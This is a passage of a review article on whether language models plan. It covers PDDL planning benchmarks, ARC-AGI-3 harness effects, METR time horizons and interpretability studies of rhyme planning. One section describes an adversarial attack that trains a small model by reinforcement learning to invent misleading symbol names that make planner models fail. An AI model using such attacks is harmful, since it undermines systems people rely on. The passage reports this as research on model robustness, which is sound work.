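Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments. He objected that writing out the 32,767 moves for the Towers of Hanoi with 15 disks takes roughly 330,000 tokens, at 10 per move, while the models had a limit of 64,000. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. He also objected that the models scored zero on versions of River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. When he asked several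 models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a firm statistical result.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They pointed out that the collapse starts far below the output limits. Solving eight disks takes 255 moves, or about 2,500 tokens, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40. DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed at eight disks when they turned off random sampling, so unlucky sampling was not the cause. On River Crossing, models mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

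Lawsen had by then revised his paper and accepted that the collapse comes before the models reach their length limits. He suggested that the models stop before they have to. This would explain a list of moves that breaks off, but not a wrong move at step 40. The evidence on length favors the Apple researchers.

The puzzles are less clear as evidence about planning. In the Towers of Hanoi a simple rule gives every move, so a long solution mostly tests execution. Meyerson and colleagues showed in their million-step experiment that voting on each move can make execution almost perfect. Writing a correct program for the puzzle is only weak evidence that a model can plan, because textbooks print one. The best evidence of poor planning is River Crossing, where solutions are short but choosing the moves is hard. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models had seen few larger versions of it in training,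 which is close to what Kambhampati's group had said about retrieval.

Other tests from that summer also gave mixed results. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against Fast Downward on a range of PDDL domains. The models did well on simpler tasks but struggled with tasks that required coordinating resources carefully.

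### Language models against competition winners

The strongest evidence of progress comes from a deliberately hard test by planning researchers. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, in which research groups enter their planning programs. They generated 45 new tasks in each domain, so no model could have seen them in training. The new Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps, compared with at most five blocks and 16 steps in PlanBench's Blocksworld problems.

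Each model received the two PDDL files, a worked example from each of two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. A task counted as solved if VAL accepted the plan, whatever its length. The conventional planners were LAMA, a common baseline in this research, and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar (the track for speed) and Scorpion Maidu (the track where any valid plan counts). They had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The latest version of the paper includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model from Google.

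| System | Solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Solved, random strings (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one that GPT-5 wrote for an elevator problem had 1,729.

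Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu depends on which domains the test includes, and a different mix could easily have reversed it. Gemini solved more tasks in four of the eight domains and fewer in the other four. Its biggest leads were in Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches to children with allergies) and Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts), where plans repeat the same pattern of actions many times. Gemini solved 89 of the 90 tasks in these two domains, and Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains combined, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini 156. Scorpion Maidu did far better in Rovers, where several vehicles have to divide the work of collecting samples and taking pictures, solving 31 tasks to Gemini's 16.

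A model can also produce a valid long plan with little search. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning and found that in Blocksworld it often put all the blocks on the table and then built the goal towers from the bottom up. This method always works and requires almost no search. A model that uses it successfully on hundreds of blocks has recalled or worked out a general method and carried it out without a mistake. This is still planning in the sense used here, because the method takes account of how each move affects later ones, but it is much easier than finding the shortest plan. The test did not require shortest plans, which conventional planners remain far better at finding.

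Replacing meaningful names with random strings lowered every model's score except GPT-3.5's, which was already zero. GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its successes and DeepSeek-R1 about two-fifths, so both still depended a good deal on meaningful names. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost under 6%. In 2023, GPT-4 solved only 12 of 600 much smaller problems with random strings, even with a worked example in the prompt.

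Fresh tasks do not rule out contamination, because a model's training data may include a great deal about the domain itself. Gemini's reasoning showed that, even with random strings, it regularly recognized Blocksworld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes) and two other domains from their structure, and could then use what it had learned about them. It never identified the other four. With random strings, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group of four, going from 104 to 97 in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its success, its score should have held up better in the domains it recognized. A model can use something it has learned without mentioning it in its reasoning, so this evidence is not conclusive, but retrieval of known domains is not a sufficient explanation for Gemini's results.

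The language models used far more computing power than the planners, which ran on a single processor core and typically solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Gemini wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens. The planners might also have solved more tasks if they had been given computing power closer to what the language models used.

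Language models also guarantee neither soundness nor completeness. A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Users can make up for the lack of soundness by checking plans with VAL and discarding invalid ones, but they have no comparable remedy for the lack of completeness. When a model fails to produce a valid plan, the user does not know whether the task is impossible or merely too hard for the model.

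*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested four models on plain-language versions of PDDL problems. Averaged over six ways of prompting, the models solved 38% of the solvable problems but recognized only 9% of the unsolvable ones. When the same models ran as agents, they solved 21% and recognized 8%. Results varied widely by model and prompt, and the best combination solved 77.5% of the solvable problems.

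### How much the names still matter

Two studies from late 2026 examined the effect of names more closely, both on models older than Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) aimed to separate the difficulty that comes from a problem's structure, which may require a long plan, from the difficulty of interpreting its vocabulary. They replaced a growing share of the action and predicate names in 40 small Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones, while keeping the shortest plan for each problem the same length.

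The only model in this experiment was Qwen 2.5-72B, an Alibaba model from 2024 that predates the company's reasoning models. It solved 67.5% of the problems with ordinary names, 47.5% with half of the names replaced and 40% with all of them replaced. It always attempted a plan, and the additional failures came from malformed actions and actions whose preconditions did not hold. With only 40 problems, the 95% intervals are wide, running from 52% to 80% for ordinary names and from 26% to 55% for meaningless ones. Still, only the words in the problems changed, so the drop measures the effect of vocabulary more cleanly than a comparison between two different sets of problems would.

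Structural difficulty is easy to estimate without solving the problem. A decades-old formula called $h_{\text{add}}$ assumes that actions never undo anything and adds up the steps needed for each part of the goal. In the three-block task above, "a on b" takes three steps (unstack c, pick up a, stack a) and "b on c" takes two, for a total of five. The shortest plan actually takes six, because the hand is full after unstacking c and must put it down, a step the formula leaves out. Debnath and colleagues found that the formula's ranking of problems closely matched their ranking by shortest plan length, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 across three domains.

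Structure alone was a poor guide to which problems Qwen could solve. When the researchers used simple structural scores to decide whether to send a problem to Qwen or to a conventional planner, the combined system solved at most 73% of the problems in any domain, although the planner could have solved all of them. After they adjusted the cutoff using 140 of Qwen's results, the best version solved at least 99% in every domain.

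Some names can hurt a model's planning more than random strings do. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, to invent names that make other models fail. They used the same kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The small model earned a reward when the target model's plan failed and a bonus for choosing names far in meaning from the originals. Another model read the target's reasoning and reported which kinds of names caused failures. A symbolic solver confirmed that each renamed task was still solvable.

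They tested the names mainly on DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's o4-mini, both from 2025, and reported that the attack also worked on Qwen3-Next-80B and gpt-oss-120b. The three tasks were deliberately easy and written in plain language. In the first, an agent in a grid had to reach an object. In the second, it had to fetch a key and unlock a door. The third was Blocksworld. The table gives the success rates when the models wrote the whole plan at once.

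| Task and model | Original names | Random English words | Optimized names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach an object, DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Reach an object, o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Unlock a door, DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Unlock a door, o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of more than 70%, describes the most severe cases. Relative to the original success rate, the losses in the table range from 40% when o4-mini had to reach an object to 83% when either model had to unlock the door. In Blocksworld, random words lowered o4-mini's success rate nearly as much as the optimized names did. Feedback helped a great deal in some cases. With the optimized names, DeepSeek-R1 still reached the object in 92% of attempts when it acted one step at a time and saw the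 result of each action.

A further test suggests why the models failed. Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to guess the ordinary meaning of each invented name from the task description. It recovered most of the meanings, even for the sets of names it had failed with, and it planned well once the tasks were rewritten using those meanings. GPT-4 had barely improved when the Arizona State group gave it a dictionary of the invented names. By 2025 a model could produce the dictionary itself, but it often did not do so before it started to plan. On the object task, its use of words that signal self-correction, such as "wait", also fell from about 61 per attempt with the original names to 4 with the optimized names it failed with.

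This failure differs from the one the retrieval hypothesis describes. The tasks need only a few steps, and the model can understand the names and can plan in familiar terms, but it has trouble doing both at once when the names are misleading. People might also make mistakes on a task in which "drop" means "pick up", but a sound planner would not, and an attacker could exploit this weakness.

Neither study tested a model that did well with random strings in the experiments of Corrêa and colleagues. In those experiments, DeepSeek-R1, apparently in a different version, solved 41% fewer problems when the names were random strings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer. Names optimized against Gemini might hurt it more than random ones do. The fragility is well established for models up to 2025, but it has not yet been measured for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, with optimized names.

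### Translating a problem for a solver

The division of planning into two jobs also explains why it is appealing to have the language model only translate a request, here into PDDL, and leave the search to a conventional planner. A model used this way is called a formalizer. Valmeekam and colleagues recommended this approach in 2024 as a way to get correct plans at a fraction of o1's cost.

But suppose someone asks for a tower with a on b and the model writes `(on b a)`. The planner will return a valid plan for the wrong tower. The plan will also pass VAL, which checks it against the same mistaken file. Such errors are harder to notice than an invalid plan because every automatic check succeeds.

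*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2026) added a one-sentence condition to standard planning problems, the equivalent of "never put b directly on the table". This consistently halved performance across four reasoning models, four formal languages and four sets of problems. Standard benchmarks describe their worlds in simple, generic terms, so a high score on them may overstate how well either approach handles a real request.

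Formalizing the task does not remove the dependence on names either. Obadinma and Zhu tested a method in which the model writes the task as an optimization problem and then writes code to solve it, and a formal planner checks the outcome. With DeepSeek-R1, this method unlocked the door in 98% of attempts under the original names and 93% under random words. With the optimized names it succeeded in only 3%, compared with 14% when the same model wrote the plan directly. The names do not affect the solver, but the model has to interpret them correctly to formalize the task.

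## Unfamiliar games and long tasks

A PDDL file lists every rule of a puzzle, so the model only has to work out which actions to take. People often have to plan without such a file. Someone who opens unfamiliar software has to find out what the buttons do before deciding which to press. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of machine intelligence, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that require this kind of discovery. The best model at release scored 0.50%. By September another had scored 99.9%, although part of the gain came from the software around the model.

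### Games without instructions

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and, depending on the game, can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), nobody tells the player what the objects represent, what the keys do or what completes a level. The games contain no words, digits or familiar pictures, and the designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games.

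The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The paper lists four abilities that the games require: exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out the goal, and planning and carrying out a route to it. A player can plan well and still lose if it gets the rules or the goal wrong.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of them finished the first time they played. The designers also ran programs that pressed keys at random for a million steps, to make sure luck alone would not get a player past the tutorial.

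The score depends on how many actions the player uses. Let $h$ be roughly the median number among the human testers who completed a level, and $a$ the number the model used. The level then scores

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap on the extra credit for beating the human figure. A model that uses twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth a weight of 5/15. A model that finishes only the first three levels, each with twice the human number of actions, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 25% = 10% for that game. The final score is the average over all games.

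A middling score can therefore mean slow play rather than failure. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. But scores below 1% do mean failure, because a model that completed only the tutorial, at human speed, would get 6.7% in a game of five levels.

Only moves in the game count as actions, and a model can reason between them with no time limit. This favors a player who works out consequences before moving. But the score doesn't separate moves made while following a bad plan from moves made to learn the rules.

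### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

The table shows results on 55 games that the foundation keeps off the public web and uses for official tests. The July result comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and both September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at the March release) | 0.50% | Standard |
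| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.16% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. Here it sends the model each new picture of the game, passes the model's move back to the game, and determines how much of its own past the model can see. Some harnesses also supply tools, such as one for running code.

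ARC Prize's Standard harness is deliberately simple and the same for every company's models. It lets the model carry written notes from one move to the next. When OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so low, it found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so the history can hold about 40 pictures at most.

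A cook might keep a log of what has gone into the oven but forget the reason for each step as soon as it is done. The log shows that the chicken went in at 5:00, but unless the cook also wrote down why the gratin is still on the counter, they have to work that out again at every step.

OpenAI then changed two settings. One kept the private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarized old material instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in this result, but ARC Prize found a larger effect in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that a model's maker has designed, which for Astra were the same two settings. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best run on the Standard harness.

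Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning per move. Across its six reasoning-effort settings, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter and between 17.5% and 62.7% on the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with memory and reasoning effort set to "none" beat Astra at maximum effort without memory by 34 points. The article also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, because the two figures come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a large gain for models released within one summer.

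Some harnesses supply part of the answer, so scores achieved with them partly measure the skill of the people who wrote them. ARC Prize built as much human knowledge as it could into one harness, which reached 95.3% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game and left it at 0% on another.

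The Provider Adapter is different because it gives the model only more of its own history. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, but 99.9% is probably the more informative figure for judging whether Astra can plan, since a plan is of little use to a player who forgets it after one move.

Practice on similar games may explain part of the rise in scores. The public games have been available since March, and a company could generate thousands like them to train its models. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the puzzles' own number code for colors in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. The foundation deliberately made the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones, so practice should help less, but how much it contributed is unknown.

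### Wrong plans and wrong rules

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* details what went wrong for the weaker models from the spring. It covers 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. Staff wrote down the correct strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. They found three recurring errors.

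The most common failure was noticing what an action did without seeing how it fitted into the game. In the game cd82, the player has to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner by turning a container to the right position and then dipping it in paint. Opus had identified the key that turned the container by step 4 and had seen another key apply the paint by step 6, but it never combined the two actions.

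The models also misidentified the games as familiar ones, such as Tetris, Sokoban or Pong. GPT-5.5 treated one game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and wasted its moves as a result.

The third error was winning a level with a mistaken idea of the rules. The game ka59 shows two characters and two outlined targets. Opus wrongly inferred that clicking teleported the active character, but the first level could be cleared anyway, and Opus did so in 37 actions. The second level required the real rules, which involve matching shapes and pushing. Opus now seemed more confident in its mistake, which had become the theory that clicking on a target fills it. It kept clicking, never recovered, and scored 2.04% for the game.

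Opus had the wrong model of the game. Clicking on each target is a good plan if clicks fill targets, so better planning with that model would not have helped. The same is true of GPT-5.5 and Breakout. The paint game comes closest to a failure of planning, because Opus knew what both keys did but did not press them in a useful order. Even there, it may not have realized that the pattern in the corner was the goal.

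GPT-5.5 often had the opposite problem from Opus: it couldn't settle on an interpretation. In a game about mirrored movement, it correctly identified the mirror effect, but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Towers of Hanoi without choosing any of them. Constantly reconsidering the rules made it hard to plan ahead. The harness may be partly responsible, since a model that loses its reasoning after each move has to interpret the game again every time. ARC Prize also had to use a special mode to get GPT-5.5 to describe its thinking, so its reasoning in the scored runs may have been different.

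These runs are therefore weak evidence that the models could not plan. GPT-5, an older model than either, had solved more than half of Corrêa and colleagues' hard planning tasks, which came with the rules stated. The spring models mostly failed before that ability would have been useful.

### Planning what to ask

Finding out the rules also takes some planning, because a player has to choose informative experiments. Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) isolated this part of the problem in *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* by using hidden automata. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one letter at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. The agent can ask whether the machine accepts a particular string, or propose a complete automaton and ask whether it is correct.

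Suppose the machine accepts "a" and "bb" but rejects "b" and "ab". It might accept every string with an even number of b's, or every string that either ends in "bb" or contains no b. Asking about "aa" wouldn't help, because both theories predict acceptance, but asking about "bab" would rule out one of them, since only the first predicts acceptance. A good questioner works out in advance what each possible answer would show.

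Reasoning models did much better than others at this, but every model's performance fell sharply as the automata grew. Menaged and colleagues found that agents chose poor questions, failed to combine the answers they received, and proposed automata badly. Algorithms designed for the task were far more reliable and needed fewer questions. Choosing questions most resembles planning, while the other two errors are closer to what Opus did in ka59. The study appeared in June 2026, before Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show what the latest models can do.

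### What GPT-6 Astra did differently

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence of planning than a high score alone would be. ARC Prize reports that, with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A player who finds the solution by trying moves in the game cannot finish in so few actions, so Astra must have done much of its trial and error in its reasoning or its activations.

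Astra's notes contain some of this work. It invented a compact shorthand for each game and used it to record where objects were, how they behaved and what to do next. In one game with colored mechanisms that change length, it wrote a plan to extend mechanism 8 to length 3, retract mechanism 10 to length 2, and then shorten mechanism 8 to length 1. The last step shortens the mechanism that the first step lengthened, so the first step presumably served only to make the second possible. A player who picked whichever move looked best at the time would have no reason to take that first step.

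ARC Prize also ran Astra in a research harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, one to model the patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. This is planning in the textbook sense, although ordinary code carried out much of the search after Astra discovered the rules and wrote the programs. The human testers had no such tools, so these results can't be fairly compared with theirs.

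Planning is also easier in these games than in most real situations, because an action in a given state always has the same effect and the goal stays fixed. ARC Prize says the games therefore do not represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

### Long tasks and METR's time horizon

METR, the organization whose data Ord and Zhao analyzed, uses tasks closer to ordinary work, most of them in software. It measures how long skilled people need for each task, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its success rate on this curve is 50%. A horizon of two hours means that the agent completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the agent works on them.

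METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR can locate the point where an agent fails half the time only if the agent fails enough of the tasks. If an agent completes nearly all the longest ones, its horizon is long, but METR cannot tell from the data how long. The figure for Opus 4.6 is therefore close to the limit of what METR can measure.

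A time horizon is different from a planning horizon, which is the number of steps ahead that a planner considers. Suppose an engineer would need 12 hours to move a large program to a new version of a library it uses. An agent can do this by changing one file, running the tests, fixing the first error and running the tests again, several hundred times. The task is long only because it has many parts. The agent needs persistence and skill at fixing errors, but it never has to plan beyond the next error message.

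Other 12-hour tasks do require foresight. If the engineer has to design a new program, a poor choice of data format in the first hour can make a feature impossible in the tenth. But an agent that works quickly can start over, which a person with a deadline might not have time to do. It is therefore impossible to tell from the finished program alone whether the agent chose the right format at the start or on the third attempt.

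The agent's stated plan doesn't help much in telling these apart. Oota and colleagues found that agents often depart from the plans they state, so a successful run may have depended little on the plan.

Long time horizons are still some evidence of planning. Trial and error works when feedback is quick and mistakes are easy to undo, but it works less well as more of the early choices constrain later ones. If METR's longest tasks contain many such choices, an agent without any foresight should fail most of them. But the time horizon is a single number for a mixture of tasks, so we can't tell from it how many are like this. A better test would compare the same agents on tasks that take humans equally long, some with many independent parts and some with early decisions that are hard to reverse, and would count the restarts. ARC-AGI-3 already penalizes wasted moves, so Astra's efficiency there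 is stronger evidence of planning than a long time horizon would be.

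## Rhyming couplets: looking for plans inside the network

A model that scores well may have looked ahead, but researchers can't tell from the score what the network represented when it chose an early step. To find out, they have studied models writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, a much smaller task than a software project. The line has to make sense and end in a rhyme. A writer who leaves the rhyme until the end may find that no rhyming word fits, so it helps to pick the last word early and build the line toward it. Researchers also know where the planned word will appear and roughly how it will sound, so they know what to look for.

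### How Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at "rabbit"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic, the team had guessed that the model wrote such lines word by word, without much forethought.

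Checking this required knowing what the network was representing at each point in the text. A language model keeps a separate list of activations for every token and updates each list layer by layer. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a block called an MLP processes each token's list separately. The units inside an MLP are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things.

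Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute network to reproduce the output of the MLPs. It uses 30 million artificial units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. They worked out what each feature represents by looking at texts that activate it. One might respond to the word "rabbit" and another to words that rhyme with "it".

They then traced the word "rabbit" back to the features that contributed to it. Important ones were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The sound of "it" had activated rhyming features, which had activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". These made "rabbit" more likely at the end of the line.

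This tracing gives only a hypothesis, because it describes the substitute network, which reproduces the original imperfectly. The researchers tested the hypothesis by intervening in Haiku itself. They pushed the "rabbit" features at the line break below zero and let the model continue. It now often ended the line with "habit", as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line also changed, losing the word "like", which had set up a comparison with an animal. The tracing had shown that the "rabbit" features helped produce that word. The same intervention had no effect at any other token.

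The researchers could also insert a plan. In 25 randomly chosen poems, they activated the features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and the model's own second line ended in "night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme but leads sensibly up to the inserted word.

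Haiku may not always plan this way. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not have planned the others, or the features may have missed the planned words. The researchers also say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are ones where it worked. The study shows that Haiku sometimes plans a line, but not how often.

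### Reading a plan and changing it

A simpler experiment would train a probe, a small model that predicts the final word from the activations at the line break. A successful probe would be weaker evidence of planning than the interventions. The line break comes right after the word to be rhymed, so attention may have copied the sound there without any later step using it. The probe may also have learned regularities in its training couplets, such as "rabbit" often following "carrot". Neither possibility would explain why changing the activations changes the line.

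Interventions can mislead too, because a feature inserted at an unnaturally high strength may affect the text in a way it never does in normal use. Suppressing a feature that is already active is better evidence, because it removes something the model was using. Lindsey and colleagues did both, and the suppression of "rabbit" is the more important result.

### Preparing for later tokens or reusing the present

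Even if a representation affects later words, the network may not have computed it for that purpose. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two explanations for why a representation helps predict later tokens. In pre-caching, the network computes information that doesn't help predict the next token but will help with later ones. With breadcrumbs, the information that helps predict the next token also happens to help with later ones.

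Training can produce pre-caching even though every prediction concerns only the next token. Later positions read the activations stored at earlier ones, so an error at a later position also leads to a correction in the earlier computation. If $\ell_j$ is the average error at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the network's weights as used at position $i$, the total adjustment follows

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

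The terms with $j = i$ improve the current prediction, and those with $j > i$ improve later ones. Wu and colleagues trained networks without the $j > i$ terms, which they call myopic training. A myopic network can use whatever earlier positions happen to have stored, but its training doesn't encourage it to store anything for later. If it does much worse than an ordinary network, the ordinary one must have been relying on pre-caching.

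They first built an artificial task that rewards preparation. The network reads a series of random numbers. At each position, it usually has to repeat the current number, but sometimes has to give the sum of a sine function applied to each of the previous ten numbers. A small network can do this well by computing and storing each sine when its number arrives, which is much easier than computing all ten at once.

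The ordinary network learned to store the sines. When it had to give the sum 30% of the time, its normalized error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic network and 1.26 for a network that always answers zero. It still learned to store them when the sum came up only 1% of the time, so about 90% of the stored values were never used.

On ordinary text, pre-caching mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter network with GPT-2's architecture both ways. The average loss was 3.28 for the ordinary version, 3.40 for the myopic one, and 5.33 for a network that could see only the current token. The myopic network therefore kept about 94% of the reduction in loss that came from seeing earlier text, so breadcrumbs supplied nearly all of that reduction.

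The gap grew with model size when they repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This time they started from models that had already had ordinary training, because training the larger ones from scratch would have required more data. Part of the larger gap may therefore reflect how much the bigger models had to unlearn.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation in Google's Gemma 2. Its experiments used linear maps to predict tokens several positions ahead from the current token's activations. These maps relied less on features that had arisen through pre-caching than on features that directly help predict the next token. So when a probe can predict upcoming words of ordinary prose from a model's activations, the usual reason is probably that neighboring predictions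 need similar information.

Haiku's "rabbit" features look more like pre-caching, because the word after the line break is "His", and knowing that the line will end with "rabbit" does little to help predict that word.

### "An accountant" in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen examined five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to find out how such planning depends on size. They used the same kind of features as the Haiku study. Their main test was the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", placed after a completed example about a biologist.

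In the 14-billion-parameter model, the words about financial records activate features for accounting and accountants at the word "is". These features activate others that promote words beginning with "acc", and then others that promote "an". The model therefore writes "an", followed by "accountant".

Only the largest model chose the article reliably, writing "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a", and those in between improved steadily with size. The features for the planned noun already existed in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so boosting them could correct mistakes. When these models chose wrongly, far fewer of the features were active than when they chose correctly.

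The "accountant" feature makes "an" more likely largely through intermediate features that promote the article. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the feature while holding all the other features fixed, so that it could act only directly on the output. The effect became much weaker, and boosting hurt as often as it helped. This weakens the objection that the network is not planning, and that the feature might promote "an" simply because the network represents the two words in similar ways.

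Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word. Sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" test this, because the model has to write "is" if the answer will be one. "Is 1 dog left" is not a stock phrase, but the larger models planned here too. Smaller models could work out the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so they failed to use the answer early enough to choose the right verb.

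These sentences meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning, but a myopic network could in principle learn to handle them. Representing "accountant" helps the model predict the next token, so training on that token alone would reward it. The planned word also comes right after the article, whereas Haiku planned "rabbit" a whole line ahead.

### Couplets in open models

Hanna and Ameisen therefore turned to couplets. They had a larger Qwen model write 985 opening lines on 43 topics, and each of the five models completed them. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time and at least matched the vowel sound about 80% of the time.

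Its method was mostly different from Haiku's. After the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It started the second line with little planning and looked up the rhyme later. About halfway through, features that recognize the approaching end of a line became active. They directed attention back to the end of the first line and brought the "-ayed" sound forward, which made "laid" more likely.

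To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. But the words before the new rhyme did not lead up to it any better than the original words did. When the researchers removed the last word and again steered the model toward the new rhyme, it produced that rhyme just as often after the original words as after the altered ones, which is evidence against strong backward planning.

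Some couplets did involve planning over a short phrase. For example, the 14-billion-parameter model sometimes activated a feature for "night" before writing "in the night". Such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets. When the researchers activated them in the middle of simple children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that led up to the feature's word, such as "had a recurring dream".

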